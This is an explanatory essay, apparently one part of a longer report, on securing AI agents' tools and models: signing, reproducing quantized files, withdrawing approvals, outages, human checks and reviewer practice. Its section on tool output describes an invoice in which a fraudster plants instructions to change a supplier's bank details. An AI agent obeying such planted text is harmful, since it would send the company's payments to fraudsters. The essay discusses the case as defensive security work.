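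Google (2025) recommends checking at every stage, from upload to use, and says that users can then trust the model, provided the training systems were not compromised, which is a large condition. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, claims that signing lets organisations verify a model's "trustworthiness". Sigstore describes its own signatures much more narrowly and more accurately.

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone quantizes it, storing its weights with fewer bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models. None recorded enough about how the file was made for an outsider to reproduce it exactly. The main file format has no field for the build environment, so publishers are only partly to blame.

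Reproducing a quantized file is better evidence that it came from the original model than a signature from the person who quantized it, since a dishonest person could sign an altered model. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying two settings missing from the published descriptions. A match confirms only the conversion, and the original model could still be malicious. A company approving a model should record the hash of the quantized file it will run, and say whether anyone has reproduced it.

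### Public logs for AI components

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how Sigstore's public log, Rekor, can record each signing of a model. The log serves the same purpose for models as Certificate Transparency for websites, and Sigstore offers a free program that monitors it for signatures made in a publisher's name.

The log helps only if publishers watch it, as Cloudflare's experience with Fina suggests. It also lists signatures, so a malicious skill that nobody signed won't appear in it. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's process, signing skills was still only a proposal.

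Registries could log their approvals in the same way. Each entry would give the component's hash, the reviewer, the verdict and the date, and a withdrawal would add a new entry instead of deleting the old one. Outsiders could then measure how long bad components stayed available, and companies could find every approval by a reviewer who turned out to be careless. Private companies might not want to publish which tools they use, but they could keep such a log internally.

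### How fast 4,000 agents learn of a withdrawal

Suppose the invoice server turns malicious and the security team takes 48 hours to notice. It withdraws the approval at once, but each agent learns of this only at its next renewal. If renewals are evenly spread, the average agent waits half a renewal period. With N agents, a detection time of D hours and a renewal period of T hours, the exposure in agent-hours is

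N × (D + T/2)

| Renewal period | Exposure if detection takes 48 hours | Exposure if detection takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,632,000 | 1,488,000 |
| One day | 240,000 | 96,000 |
| One hour | 194,000 | 50,000 |

When detection takes 48 hours, moving from monthly to daily renewal removes 85% of the exposure. Moving from daily to hourly removes only another 46,000 agent-hours and leaves the 192,000 that build up before anyone notices the problem. With daily renewal, noticing the problem 12 hours sooner would remove slightly more exposure than switching to hourly renewal.

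The sandbox can help with detection, because the security team has a reason to investigate when a server suddenly tries to contact an unknown address. The company could also start with 40 agents. If the problem appeared and someone caught it within those first 48 hours, exposure before detection would be 1,920 agent-hours instead of 192,000.

Agent-hours are a rough measure of harm. A server that steals passwords can do most of its damage in the first minute, as the altered Trivy did, so even hourly renewal would come too late. Keeping passwords away from the server helps much more in that case.

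The company also needs its own way to withdraw approvals. *Model Context Protocol's MCP Registry Aggregators* asks marketplaces to collect the official registry's data about once an hour and doesn't guarantee that the registry will be available. If a marketplace and the company's own catalogue each copied changes hourly, together they would delay a withdrawal by an hour on average, or 4,000 agent-hours, which is small if everything works. But a marketplace may choose to keep a server that is marked as deleted in the registry, and then the deletion might never reach the company's agents.

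### When a status check fails

The MCP registry once made the mistake of accepting entries it had failed to check. Before accepting a Docker image, it was supposed to confirm that the image contained the publisher's registered name. If the site hosting the image refused the registry's request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. *OSV's CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how this let publishers list images they didn't control under their own names. The registry treated such failures as errors for its other package types, and later fixed the Docker check.

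Rejecting a new entry until the check works delays the publisher only briefly, but stopping agents that are already working is more disruptive. If the company's status server is down for nine hours a year and every agent immediately stops using the invoice server, the company loses 36,000 agent-hours of access. If the agents carry on indefinitely without the check, an attacker can keep a withdrawn server in use by blocking the check, as with web certificates.

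A better arrangement is to make each permission last 24 hours and have agents renew it every 12. An outage shorter than 12 hours then stops no agents. With detection at 48 hours, exposure is normally 216,000 agent-hours. If an attacker blocks all renewals after the withdrawal, the permissions still expire an average of 18 hours later, and exposure rises to 264,000 agent-hours. The company could also require a live check before an agent drafts a payment, but let it keep searching invoices during an outage.

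Agents must also be able to recognise an old reply. Otherwise an attacker could save yesterday's "approved" message and send it again today. Sigstore solves a similar problem by distributing its keys in a way that lets users detect outdated ones.

### Who may withdraw, and who may object

One security officer should be able to suspend the invoice server, but restoring it should require two people. A mistaken suspension disrupts some work, while a mistaken restoration could expose all 4,000 agents. Sigstore is similarly cautious with its most important keys, and its documentation recommends requiring three of five keyholders to approve new keys.

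The publisher may also want to withdraw a version, perhaps because it has found a flaw. A copy of the MCP registry's code on GitCode shows that developers added this option in February 2026 for reasons including rebranding, the end of support and security problems. But according to the registry's guidance for marketplaces, "deleted" typically means that a server broke the moderation policy and may be malware. An agent that receives only "deleted" can't tell whether to delete stolen data or look for the product's new name. Every withdrawal should come with a reason and a note on whether users need to act.

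According to Model Context Protocol, publishers can appeal the registry's decision by opening an issue on GitHub, but the policy doesn't set a deadline or promise that someone new will decide the appeal. Inside the company, the finance department should be able to appeal a suspension to someone other than the officer who ordered it and get an answer within two working days. The suspension should normally stay in force until then. If customers have no accepted way to argue that a withdrawal will hurt them, they may go to court, as happened with DigiCert.

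The company should rehearse all this at least once a year by approving a harmless test server, withdrawing the approval and counting the agents that still call the server a day later. Suppose 60 do, because someone copied the server's address into their settings. If those 60 kept using a malicious server for 30 days, they would add 43,200 agent-hours, almost as much as the 48,000 that daily renewal adds across all agents, including those 60.

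### Keeping reviewers, users and agents careful

The easiest way to counter complacency is to word approvals more precisely. "Approved" could become "Our engineer read version 2.4.1 on 2 December. Nobody has tested it with hostile invoices." NVIDIA is similarly clear in its documentation: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." But it partly undermines this warning in its blog post by saying that "no manual auditing per install is required" because the agent loads the skill card. A card can answer useful questions, but it is the publisher's description of the skill, so reading it is not an audit.

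Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording changes what people do with AI components. Research on browser padlocks suggests it may not change much, because a plain statement that the connection was secure also reassured people about the shop. Clear wording is worth having because it takes almost no effort, but a company shouldn't depend on it.

Permission checks are more reliable when they ignore approval status. The program that runs the agent would ask a person before any payment draft above $10,000, whether the request came through an approved server or an unknown one. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) describe this program in *MCP-DPT* as the last point where software can stop an action before a tool runs. They also found that existing MCP defences focus on the tools and leave gaps in the programs, connections and registries around them.

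These checks take people's time. Suppose each of the 4,000 agents makes 50 searches and one payment draft a day, and a person takes 30 seconds to answer each question. Asking about every draft would take 33 hours of staff time a day. Asking about the searches as well would take 1,700 hours, and people would soon stop reading the questions. The company should therefore ask only about actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

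The agent should also treat an approved tool's output as untrusted. The invoice server may work correctly and still deliver an invoice in which a fraudster has written instructions to change the supplier's bank details. The security team's approval covered the server's code but not the contents of invoices. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions may help, but the company shouldn't rely on that alone. It can also block the agent from changing bank details or sending outside email in any task that has read an invoice. Some legitimate tasks, such as answering a supplier's question about a bill, will then need a person's help.

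Reviewers need tests of their own, because they may go months without seeing a malicious component. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people in laboratory searches missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) describes several attempts to correct this, most of which failed, but short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback worked.

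The same pattern appeared when 125 new American airport screeners searched simulated bags (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). They found more of the threats when half the bags contained one than when threats were rare. After that round, which included feedback, they also did better when threats became rare again. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

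The security team could copy this by mixing 20 deliberately flawed servers into a year's submissions and telling reviewers the answer after each decision. At three hours each, the extra reviews would take 60 hours. Catching 17 would suggest a detection rate of 85%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Reviewers would probably raise more false alarms, because in the laboratory the practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects. Reading code differs from looking at X-rays, so the company should check whether the tests improve its own reviewers' results before repeating them every year.

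### One neutral marketplace or several reviewers

Each platform builds its own way of distributing plugins. Forkast, a news site, points out that the shared Agent Plugins 1.0 format leaves out marketplaces, provenance checks, permissions and sandboxing. One proposal is for the industry to replace the separate stores with a single neutral marketplace, where no platform could favour its own products. A publisher would submit a skill once, one team would review it, and one withdrawal would reach everybody.

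That one review is hard to do well. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes repositories of modules certified by people, with verified origins and signed distribution. This could work for a small collection of important components, but not for a catalogue as busy as ClawHub's. If reviewers worked at the pace Liu, Wang and colleagues did when labelling skills by hand, 2,000 publications a day would require about 160 full-time reviewers. A neutral marketplace open to everyone would have to rely on scanners for most skills, and any harmful skill they missed would reach every platform.

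*Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026) proposes instead that an agent trust a skill because of the web address that serves it, without any central registry. This would remove the marketplace as a common point of failure. However, agents would still depend on web certificates, which don't certify a site's contents, and the site's owner could change the skill later.

Koc and colleagues conclude from their scanners' disagreements that registries need several layers of review. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes hybrid registries that share a catalogue but let each user override it. It is probably best to centralise facts and keep judgements separate. Everyone benefits from one neutral list of publishers, hashes and withdrawals. Several independent reviewers could then add their verdicts on safety, and each company would decide whether a component suited its own work.

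The MCP registry is already close to being the shared list. Model Context Protocol lists Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among the registry's backers, and marketplaces can add scan results to its entries. The sample result in the registry's instructions includes a date and "0" vulnerabilities, but not the scanner's name or what it looked for. With those details, a company could require agreement between two reviewers that used different methods, rather than risk counting the same scan twice.

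### What a small organisation can afford

If reviewing the invoice server takes eight hours at $100 an hour, the company with 4,000 agents pays 20 cents per agent. A firm with ten agents would pay $80 per agent for the same work, and it probably employs nobody who could do it, so it has to rely on other people's reviews.

Sigstore suggests that a small organisation may need only to require signatures from one fixed party and keep a list of withdrawn components. This is a sensible start, but it leaves the firm exposed to that party's mistakes. The firm can limit the damage without reading the server's code. It can give the server a separate login that can read invoices but not pay them, run it in a sandbox, and wait a few days before installing ordinary updates.

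It should also use fewer tools, since someone has to watch for problems with each one. If a problem appears, one employee can remove the server from all ten agents by hand in a few minutes, without a renewal system.
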